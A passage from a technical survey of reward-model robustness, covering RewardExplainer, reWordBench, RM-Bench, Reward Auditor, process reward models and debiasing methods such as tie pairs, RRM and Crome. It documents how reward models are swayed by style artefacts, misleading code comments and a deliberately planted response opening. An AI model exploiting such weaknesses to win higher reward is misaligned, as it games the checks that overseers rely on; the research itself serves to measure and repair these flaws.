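The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial preferences for headers, lists or openings such as "Sure", the language model suggested the right feature most reliably when the answers were a reasonable mix of ones with and without it. If a feature never appears in the sampled answers, the search can find it only as a variation on something else, which is how it found triple spacing.

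### Explaining preferences and repairing them

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. Given a prompt and two responses, this explainer suggests which behaviour earns the higher-scoring response its score. They tested each explanation with two edits. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response (ADD) should raise its score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response (REMOVE) should lower its score.

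For example, RM-Mistral-7B preferred one of two answers that sorted a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit into predators and prey. One possible reason was that the preferred answer used bullet points or labels. Adding them to the other answer raised its score by 1.21, and removing them from the preferred answer lowered its score by 0.78.

Requiring both edits to succeed partly protects against the problem that RATE addresses. Suppose the behaviour is worth $e$ points and any rewrite shifts the score by $s$. ADD then changes the score by $e+s$ and REMOVE changes it by $-e+s$, so both move in the expected direction only if $e>|s|$. A rewriter that only tidies the text would raise both scores, and the explanation would fail. However, a change of any size counts as a success, so if scores moved up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass.

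He and colleagues used these tests to train the explainer. They first taught it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then applied DPO, using explanations that passed both tests as the chosen responses. With FsfairX as the reward model and a 4-billion-parameter explainer, the share of explanations passing both tests rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

To keep the edits small, a language model first quotes short phrases from each response as evidence of the behaviour, and discards the explanation if the behaviour isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response. The rewriter then centres its edits on those phrases. On 50 response pairs, GPT-5 mini rated these edits 9.60 out of 10 for ADD and 9.32 for REMOVE. Without the evidence step, the ratings were 9.38 and 7.97, so the step mainly helps with removal. GPT-5 mini was rating its own edits, but GPT-4.1 mini gave similar ratings.

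A rewrite can be rated highly and still change the substance of a response. One explanation was that the better answer to "Why can cattle fly?" addressed the question directly before giving context. The ADD edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled response that implied cattle have wings, which made the response more correct as well as more direct. Its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03.

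He and colleagues then looked for explanations that might point to biases. From 50 pairs per reward model, they kept the explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, these came down to six habits:

- padding
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope
- assertive phrasing
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

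To repair a reward model, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write the biased habits into rejected responses from Skywork's preference data. A second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better and didn't share the habit. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after the repair. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

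| Reward model | RewardHackBench | Its style category | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 72.0 / 75.7 / 75.1 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

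The repair gave the best result on both bias benchmarks for all three reward models, with little change in general ability. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary fine-tuning alone produced 60 to 71% of the improvement. The evidence for the repair is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX gained 7.8 points with it and 2.5 without it, though the newer Skywork model gained less than a point either way. The repair did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in RewardHackBench's style category for any of the three models.

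## Measuring robustness to style and sensitivity to substance

A test of robustness to style needs to be paired with a test of whether the reward model still responds to substance, because a useless model can pass the first. A reward model that gave every response a score of zero would have a win rate of 50% for bold, lists and emojis, since ties count as half, and RATE would estimate that no feature affects its scores.

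### Three separate properties

Let $s(y)$ be a version of response $y$ with the same substance in a different style, and let $c(y)$ be a version in the same style with an error added. A reward model has score invariance if a change of style hardly moves the score:

$$\big|r(x,s(y))-r(x,y)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for some small }\varepsilon.$$

It has ranking robustness if two responses stay in the same order after changes of style $s_1$ and $s_2$, which may be the same change or different ones:

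$$\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_1)>r(x,y_2)\big]=\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,s_1(y_1))>r(x,s_2(y_2))\big].$$

It has sensitivity if the error lowers the score:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,c(y))>0.$$

Suppose three reward models score a correct and an incorrect answer, each in plain text and as a list.

| Reward model | Correct, plain | Correct, list | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
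| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly invariant to style but not sensitive to substance. Model B is sensitive, since it scores the correct answer one point higher in either style. Reformatting both answers as lists keeps their order but changes their scores by three points, so Model B is not invariant. Model C's scores change by at most 0.02, but that is enough to reverse the order. A robust ranking doesn't imply sensitivity either, because a reward model that always preferred the incorrect answer would also rank the answers the same way in every style.

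Exact invariance guarantees a robust ranking because the scores never change. If each score can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the ranking of two responses is guaranteed to hold only when the margin between them is above $2\varepsilon$. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat had a margin of 0.01, so even a very small change in their scores could have reversed their order.

Model B's ranking is robust only if both answers change in the same way. If only the incorrect answer becomes a list, it wins by 3 to 1. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus $b$ to a list's score, and the correct answer leads by $\Delta$ in plain text. Turning both answers into lists leaves the margin at $\Delta$, while turning only the incorrect one into a list reduces it to $\Delta-b$, so a test that changes both answers in the same way can't detect the bonus, however large it is.

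### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Nine controlled transformations follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around every punctuation mark. Ten naturalistic ones imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in practice, such as typos, paraphrases, or speech recognition errors. The other nine each target a single domain, and Swap Format is the one for mathematics.

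Wu and colleagues mainly test ranking robustness, because few rewrites are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes it a little uglier, so a lower score could be fair. But if both responses get the quotation marks, their order should stay the same. They measure the drop in ranking accuracy only on the pairs to which a transformation applies.

This drop is a net figure:

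$$\text{drop}=P(\text{right}\to\text{wrong})-P(\text{wrong}\to\text{right}).$$

A one-point drop in accuracy could mean that 1% of pairs changed order, or that 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The drop can therefore understate how often the ranking changes.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of the ten reward models before and after five transformations. The paraphrases exclude mathematics and code. The last three columns use RewardBench's 164 Python pairs, in which one program works and the other has a bug.

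| Reward model | Paraphrase | Spaces around punctuation | Minified code | "# bad" on every line of both | "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90 → 76 | 91 → 90 | 96 → 88 | 96 → 90 | 96 → 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 → 75 | 92 → 91 | 93 → 91 | 93 → 93 | 93 → 22 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85 → 73 | 88 → 86 | 86 → 85 | 86 → 89 | 86 → 15 |
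| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75 → 65 | 71 → 69 | 70 → 73 | 70 → 91 | 70 → 18 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88 → 80 | 89 → 89 | 96 → 94 | 96 → 94 | 96 → 56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83 → 68 | 85 → 82 | 80 → 62 | 80 → 60 | 80 → 39 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92 → 82 | 93 → 92 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 |

Extra spaces around punctuation lowered performance by no more than about two points for any of the ten models, while paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points for these seven. Minifying the code sharply lowered performance only for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The others apparently responded to the bug much as before, even with one-letter variable names.

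The comments illustrate the difference between changing both responses in the same way and changing them in opposite ways. When every line of both programs ended in "# bad", GRM-Llama3.2-3B lost six points of accuracy. When the correct program had "# bad" and the buggy one had "# good", it lost 86 points and fell to 10%. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% in that test. A modest loss would be understandable with such strange comments, but they don't change what the code does, and for GRM-Llama3.2-3B they outweighed the code in nearly every pair. QRM-Llama3.1-8B again behaved oddly, gaining more than 20 points when "# bad" was added to both programs.

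The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs did not rank first of the seven classifiers under 18 of the 28 transformations. This is weak evidence about that model, because three of the seven had an accuracy of about 92% on the full set and a tiny change could reorder them. But it is a good reason not to choose a reward model because of a narrow lead on RewardBench.

Some of the rewrites change the meaning. In one example, the prompt asks for two species that live in the ocean, and the chosen response, "Dolphin and shark," becomes "Dolphin in Shark" after speech synthesis and recognition. For three of the noisier transformations, Wu and colleagues required a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.7, but this can't guarantee that a rewrite will preserve the word that decides the answer. They told Llama-3-70B to keep both the meaning and the style in its paraphrases,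 which therefore test sensitivity to wording more than to formatting. They checked a small sample of the paraphrases by hand. Most transformations also alter the prompt, which may cause some of the damage.

Flawed paraphrases probably don't explain the whole loss. Suppose a bad paraphrase removes all difference in quality between the two responses, so that the reward model is right half the time. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B to fall from 91% to 75% for this reason alone, the paraphraser would have to ruin

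$$\frac{0.91-0.75}{0.91-0.50}\approx 39\%$$

of the pairs. That is a lot for a capable model with instructions to change nothing, though the share would be lower if some paraphrases made the rejected response better than the chosen one.

### RM-Bench

RM-Bench gives the two responses different styles, so a reward model's fixed bonus for one style changes the difference between their scores. Its more than 1,300 prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert a factual error, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one correct and one incorrect, using reference answers and unit tests to tell them apart.

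In one code problem, a function must round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The incorrect answer uses Python's built-in `round` and wrongly describes it as rounding halves away from zero. `round` rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so 14.5 becomes 14 instead of 15. The two answers look much alike, and a reward model has to account for this detail to prefer the correct one.

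The original responses were detailed and used Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise version. Each prompt thus has three correct and three incorrect responses, which give nine comparisons. Here is an invented set of results, with ranking accuracy in per cent:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, Markdown |
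|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | 74 | 48 | 34 |
| **Correct, detailed** | 88 | 72 | 56 |
| **Correct, Markdown** | 94 | 85 | 70 |

The Normal score, $(74+72+70)/3=72$, is the average of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. The Easy score, $(88+94+85)/3=89$, is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response is more elaborate. The Hard score, $(48+34+56)/3=46$, is the average of the three cells above it, where the incorrect response is more elaborate. The average of all nine cells is 69.

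A reward model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, and one that always chose the plainer response would score the reverse. A high Hard score can therefore come from a bias towards plain text, which can happen when debiasing goes too far, so it is hard to interpret without the Easy score. The Normal score best measures sensitivity to substance, because neither response has an advantage in style.

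### Hard scores from 2024 to 2026

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the reward models on RM-Bench in 2024, but it scored 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues give this figure in their abstract as the state of the art, though it wasn't the highest Hard score. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose score is an implicit reward, reached 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, so it favoured plainer responses, the opposite of Skywork's bias.

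The 46.6% is also an average over domains with very different scores. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.9% on Hard in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, but about 93% in safety. Without safety, its Hard score would have been 31%. In safety, one response helps and the other refuses, and this difference is evidently large enough to outweigh the effect of Markdown on the reward.

The table compares models from that evaluation with scores published in 2026. The scores for the larger Skywork-V2 models come from *Open Rubric System* (2026), those for the smallest one from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and those for the two judges from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

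| Reward model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published in 2024** | | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Classifier with several scores | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Implicit reward | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| **Published in 2026** | | | | | |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 3 0.6B | Classifier | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
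| Skywork-V2, Qwen 3 8B | Classifier | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | Judge | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| BR-RM, Qwen 8B | Judge | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 15.6 |

The best Hard score is now 86.5%, which *Open Rubric System* reports for Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1. Its Normal score is also 20 points higher than the 2024 Skywork model's, so it is more sensitive to errors as well as less dependent on style. Size doesn't explain the progress, since in *Patterning in Practice* the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-V2 beats a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 by 54.8 to 42.1 on Hard. BR-RM, the best judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, also scores well above the 2024 models, but about ten points below the best classifier.

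Published scores for the same model can differ considerably between papers. InternLM2-20B has a Hard score of 50.7 in Liu and colleagues' 2024 results and 62.8 in *Open Rubric System*. The rise from 46.6 to 86.5 is far larger than this gap, but a difference of a few points between scores from different papers isn't meaningful.

The best model on Hard, Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1, is also the one whose scores went up for triple spacing between words. RM-Bench can't detect this bias because it tests only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention another bias that no cell of the matrix measures, which is that one of their older reward models strongly preferred code without any explanation.

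### What changes between the styles

RM-Bench's concise responses contain less information than its detailed ones. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one. The detailed answer about Schrödinger's cat says who devised the thought experiment and when, and explains that it isn't a real experiment. The concise one is a single sentence. Someone who wanted to learn about the topic might reasonably prefer a long answer with one error to a short one with none, especially if the error is minor. Summarizing an incorrect response might also remove the inserted error, so that a response labelled incorrect would be correct.

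Even the change from Markdown to plain text removes content as well as formatting. Correct mathematics answers shrink from 720 tokens to 500, and safety answers from 385 to 172. The Markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, while the plain version omits all three. Some of the apparent preference for Markdown may therefore be a preference for fuller answers.

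The effect of style is easiest to isolate in code. Removing the Markdown shortens a correct answer only from 664 tokens to 628, and the concise version still has 503. A working program also remains correct however little explanation surrounds it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.9% on Easy, 56.9% on Normal and 30.7% on Hard for code, so lost content is unlikely to explain most of its style bias. On Normal, where the styles matched, the model ranked working code above buggy code only slightly more often than not. With scores this close, even a small bonus for style could decide the ranking.

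A separate score for correctness doesn't necessarily solve this. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each response one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Ideally, adding detail would raise only the verbosity score and adding an error would lower only the correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness score clearly separated correct from incorrect responses only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores of the two groups largely overlapped.

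They also compared classifiers with implicit rewards trained on the same four datasets. The implicit rewards had higher average accuracy on all four, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, as long as the calculation included the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards are less robust to paraphrases, so neither type of reward is more robust in every respect. The two findings are compatible because a reward could depend heavily on exact wording and still be less biased towards length and Markdown.

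RM-Bench predicts the performance of trained policies somewhat better than RewardBench does, but the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance after PPO on tests of mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models in the comparison, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

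### Matching answers to questions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, test sensitivity without inserting errors. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory" are both good answers, but each is right for only one question.

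Let $y_A$ be the answer to prompt $x_A$ and $y_B$ the answer to $x_B$. Over $N$ such examples, the two measures are

$$C_{\text{res}}=\frac1N\sum\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_A,y_B)\big],\qquad C_{\text{ins}}=\frac1N\sum\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_B,y_A)\big].$$

Response consistency, $C_{\text{res}}$, is the share of cases in which the reward model prefers the right answer for a given prompt. Instruction consistency, $C_{\text{ins}}$, is the share in which an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

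The examples come from datasets for technical question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, on these datasets. The reward models averaged 53.6% on $C_{\text{res}}$ and 49.4% on $C_{\text{ins}}$, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples, and their majority vote scored 82.8% and 81.7% respectively.

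The low $C_{\text{res}}$ is a real failure, because a reward model is meant to choose between responses to the same prompt. The training data may explain it, since both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the same prompt, and whether a response fits the prompt therefore rarely distinguishes the chosen one from the rejected one. In the two-feature reward, a feature that doesn't differ within pairs gets no gradient. A reward model trained this way can learn to reward the general features of a good answer without learning to reward answers for fitting the prompt.

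The low $C_{\text{ins}}$ is much weaker evidence of a fault. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't determine $C_{\text{ins}}$, and best-of-n selection doesn't require it to be high. These results also come from small, early reward models, so the gap to human performance may have narrowed since.

### Testing whether a drop is real

A reward model can become less confident without any change in its accuracy. If a rewrite reduces a pair's margin from 3.0 to 0.5, the ranking is still right, but the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response falls from 0.95 to 0.62. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability as a measure of confidence and tests whether a given type of rewrite lowers it systematically.

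For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the rewrite from the confidence before it. If $\overline{\Delta}$ is the average of these drops over $N$ pairs and $\text{sd}$ is their standard deviation, the effect size and test statistic are

$$e=\frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{sd}},\qquad t=\frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{sd}/\sqrt N}.$$

If the rewrite had no systematic effect, each drop would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the drops at random $B$ times and counts the number of times, $c$, that $t$ is at least as large as in the real data. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

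Suppose five pairs have drops of 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.04. The average is 0.05 and the effect size is about 1.1, which is large. The signs can be assigned in only 32 ways, two of which give an average at least as large as the observed one. The exact p-value is therefore $2/32$, or about 0.06, so these five pairs don't establish the effect at the 5% level.

Zang and colleagues tested ten kinds of rewrite. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. They therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. A reward model fails a test only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a set tolerance. The user chooses this tolerance, which has no universal value.

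Five of the rewrites add noise to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, converting it to Markdown, translating it, or translating it and adding structure. On RM-Bench's chat prompts, Zang and colleagues counted 21 of the 26 reward models as failing, and changing the responses generally did more harm than adding noise to the prompt.

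Synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 reward models, while Markdown did so for nine and greater length for four. Both responses in a pair get the same treatment, so a fixed bonus for Markdown or length cancels out, as it did in reWordBench. The low counts for Markdown and length therefore don't mean that few reward models are biased towards them. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the largest effect size for Markdown, 0.91, despite its high Hard score on RM-Bench. Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1 became more confident when both responses were longer or in Markdown, but synonyms lowered its confidence with an effect size of 0.45.

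The synonym test may overstate the problem, however. A chat pair in RM-Bench can differ by one decisive word, such as "superposition" instead of "entanglement", and an automatic substitution could replace that word with a less precise one. Translating the responses to an English prompt also changes more than their style, although it should affect both equally.

Reward models lost much less confidence in mathematics and code than in chat or safety. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness in objective domains, but these reward models may have had little confidence to lose. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 evaluation, Normal scores in code were only 48% to 61%, and a reward model that scores near chance before the rewrite can't get much worse.

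Zang and colleagues tested whether these results matter for training. They took five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on rewritten data. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of its rewritten-data policy against its clean-data policy was −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so it is probably weaker across ordinary reward models.

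### Process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* measured both the invariance and the sensitivity of scores from two process reward models for mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote worked solutions or the questions they answered, and a second check confirmed that each rewrite made the intended kind of change. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
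|---|---|---|
| **Same substance** | | |
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More wordy | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Less wordy | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Different substance** | | |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

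Both models were close to invariant to changes of style. The standard deviations were at most 0.08, so the small average changes were not the result of large rises and falls cancelling out. But many changes of substance also had little effect. Even for unfounded assumptions, which sharply lowered the Qwen model's average score, the results formed two groups, with some solutions losing nearly their whole score and many others losing almost nothing.

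The two models also missed different errors. Qwen's model was much better at penalising changed numbers and unfounded assumptions, while Skywork's reacted more when the question was missing. According to the paper's text, Skywork's model reliably penalised unrelated questions and Qwen's mostly didn't, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite.

Some of the difference comes from what the scores are meant to measure. Skywork's model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen's model is meant to identify the first mistake, so they used its lowest score for any step. One added assumption was that two numbers were both greater than 20. If the rest of the solution never uses it, the final answer may still be right, and a small drop in the estimated chance of success would be reasonable. Changing the numbers in the question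 is a clearer test, because the old solution then usually gives the wrong answer. Skywork's model lowered its score by only 0.45 on average in that test.

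## Teaching invariance through extra or reweighted training pairs

A developer can weaken the link between a feature, such as lists, and the "chosen" label by adding pairs in which the feature gives no advantage, or by reducing the weight of pairs that teach the model to prefer it. These methods leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged or add one term to it.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the reliance on such features. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that it comes from the distribution of the training data and persists even with unlimited data from that distribution. In the two-feature reward, the weight $b$ on lists learned from Skywork's data would stay at about 0.64 whether there were a thousand pairs or a million.

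### Ties and losses

An added pair can work against the list by having it in the rejected response. Alternatively, the pair can consist of two equally good responses, only one of them with a list, and carry the label "tie". If the two scores differ by $d$, the tie loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(d)+\ln\sigma(-d)\big].$$

This is the average of the Bradley–Terry losses for the two possible labels, and it is smallest at $d=0$. If the responses differ only in the list, a step of gradient descent changes $b$ in proportion to

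$$-\big(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12\big)\ \text{ for a tie},\qquad -\sigma(b)\ \text{ for a list in the rejected response}.$$

At $b=0.64$ these are about −0.16 for the tie and −0.66 for the rejected list. At $b=0$ the tie has no further effect, but the rejected list still pushes $b$ down with a force of −0.5. A tie therefore trains the reward model to ignore lists, whereas a list in the rejected response trains it to penalise them, unless other pairs counteract this or the difference in quality already explains the label.

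Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list, and the list wins 655 of them. Adding 750 pairs with the list in the rejected response gives $b=\ln(655/1095)\approx-0.51$, so the reward model now prefers plain text. Adding 310 such pairs would have brought $b$ to zero, but that number depends on the strength of the original correlation. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so adding 750 ties instead gives $b=\ln(1030/720)\approx0.36$. Ties can't make $b$ negative in this model, but it takes 6,750 of them to bring the predicted preference for lists down to 52%. The reward model then still prefers the list when quality is equal, but a much smaller difference in quality outweighs it.

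Fewer ties may be enough if the developer chooses them well, because a tie whose responses already get equal scores changes nothing. Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues show that the expected benefit of a tie in DPO is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on artefacts about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

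### RRM: responses from other prompts

RRM stands for "robust reward model". For each training pair, the method draws two other pairs at random, which gives the prompt six responses: two written for it and four written for other prompts. There are 15 ways to pair them:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response was written for the prompt and the other wasn't. The one written for the prompt wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
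- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Suppose 30% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bold, independently of each other. In the original pairs where only one response has bold, that response wins 63% of the time. In the eight mixed pairs, bold is equally common in winning and losing responses, because chosen and rejected responses each win as often as they lose. Across all 15 pairs, with ties counted as half a win, the bold response wins only 51% of the time. The extra pairs also weaken the link between winning and length, emojis or any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, without anyone having to identify the artefact or rewrite a response.

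*RRM* tests the method on the 700,000 pairs of RLHFlow-Preference with a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it. This model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, with a target of 50% for ties. Many of the extra pairs are too easy to be useful, so the researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept about a third of the scored pairs, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs.

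Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6% and Safety from 78.5% to 83.9%, but Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The gain on Chat Hard may not come from removing artefacts, because the mixed pairs directly teach a reward model to prefer answers that fit the prompt, and much of Chat Hard tests this preference. Part of the fall in Reasoning could be harmless, since a reward model that no longer relies on boxed answers loses an advantage on the mathematics pairs.

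In a more direct test, the researchers planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 new responses per prompt, added the same opening to between 5% and 50% of them, and used each reward model to pick the best. The ordinary model picked responses with the opening more often than the RRM did. A second test, in which some chosen responses were entirely in bold and some ended in an emoji, gave a similar result.

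The effect carried over to policies. DPO policies trained on the RRM's labels wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for those trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered it only to 51.7%, so the mixed pairs appear to account for most of the improvement.

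RRM's method is too broad because it treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact. A response with instructions for a crime is worse than a harmless one under almost any prompt, yet the method labels them a tie if both were written for other prompts. If only the harmful response was written for the prompt, the method labels it the winner. *RRM* acknowledges this problem and suggests filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model. The same objection applies to factual errors and bad spelling.

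### Writing the bias into rejected responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted one known bias at a time. They took pairs from Skywork's preference data in which neither response showed the feature behind that bias, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. For the structure and jargon biases, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data closer to ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned four existing reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, for three epochs.

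The table shows the change in skew (preference for the feature) and miscalibration (disagreement with raters), in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Rewritten pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
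| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between reward models and raters fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The method worked best where the reward models had favoured a feature much more than people did. They had scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and fine-tuning reduced this to about 22%, close to the raters' 20.9%. For length, the skew fell from 60.1% to about 45%, still above the raters' 33.7%.

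Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred the structured version as often as the raters did, 89.5% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered the models' rate to about 80% and raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%. For sycophancy, which the models already favoured too little, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to over-correction. This fits how the gradient works, since it lowers the weight of a feature in the rejected response whatever that weight was at the start. The confidence intervals for both increases include zero, so neither is firmly established.

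A reward model that still scores the structured version higher 80% of the time has no overall preference against structure. But nothing in these pairs would stop further training from creating one. The outcome depends on the number of pairs and epochs and on the strength of the original preference. In the two-feature reward, putting the list in the chosen response in half of the new pairs would remove this problem, because 375 wins and 375 losses for the list have the same effect as 750 ties.

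That change would fix another weakness. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, so its phrasing now predicts the "rejected" label, and a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style along with the jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, the average RewardBench score fell by only about 0.9 points, but RewardBench isn't designed to detect whether a reward model penalises one language model's phrasing.

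### Crome: better and worse versions, plus ties

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, starts from the qualities of a good answer rather than from the artefacts. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that a good answer to the prompt should have. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. For each attribute, the model then writes a version of the rejected response that is better on that attribute and a version of the chosen response that is worse on it. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labelled "chosen". This gives up to ten new pairs for each original pair. The rewrite is the chosen response in half of the new pairs, so the language model's phrasing doesn't predict the label.

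These pairs are meant to teach sensitivity. To teach invariance, Crome takes two responses to the same prompt and labels them a tie under an unrelated prompt. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, two summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a comedy from 1621, become answers to a programmer's question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial communication. The training loss is

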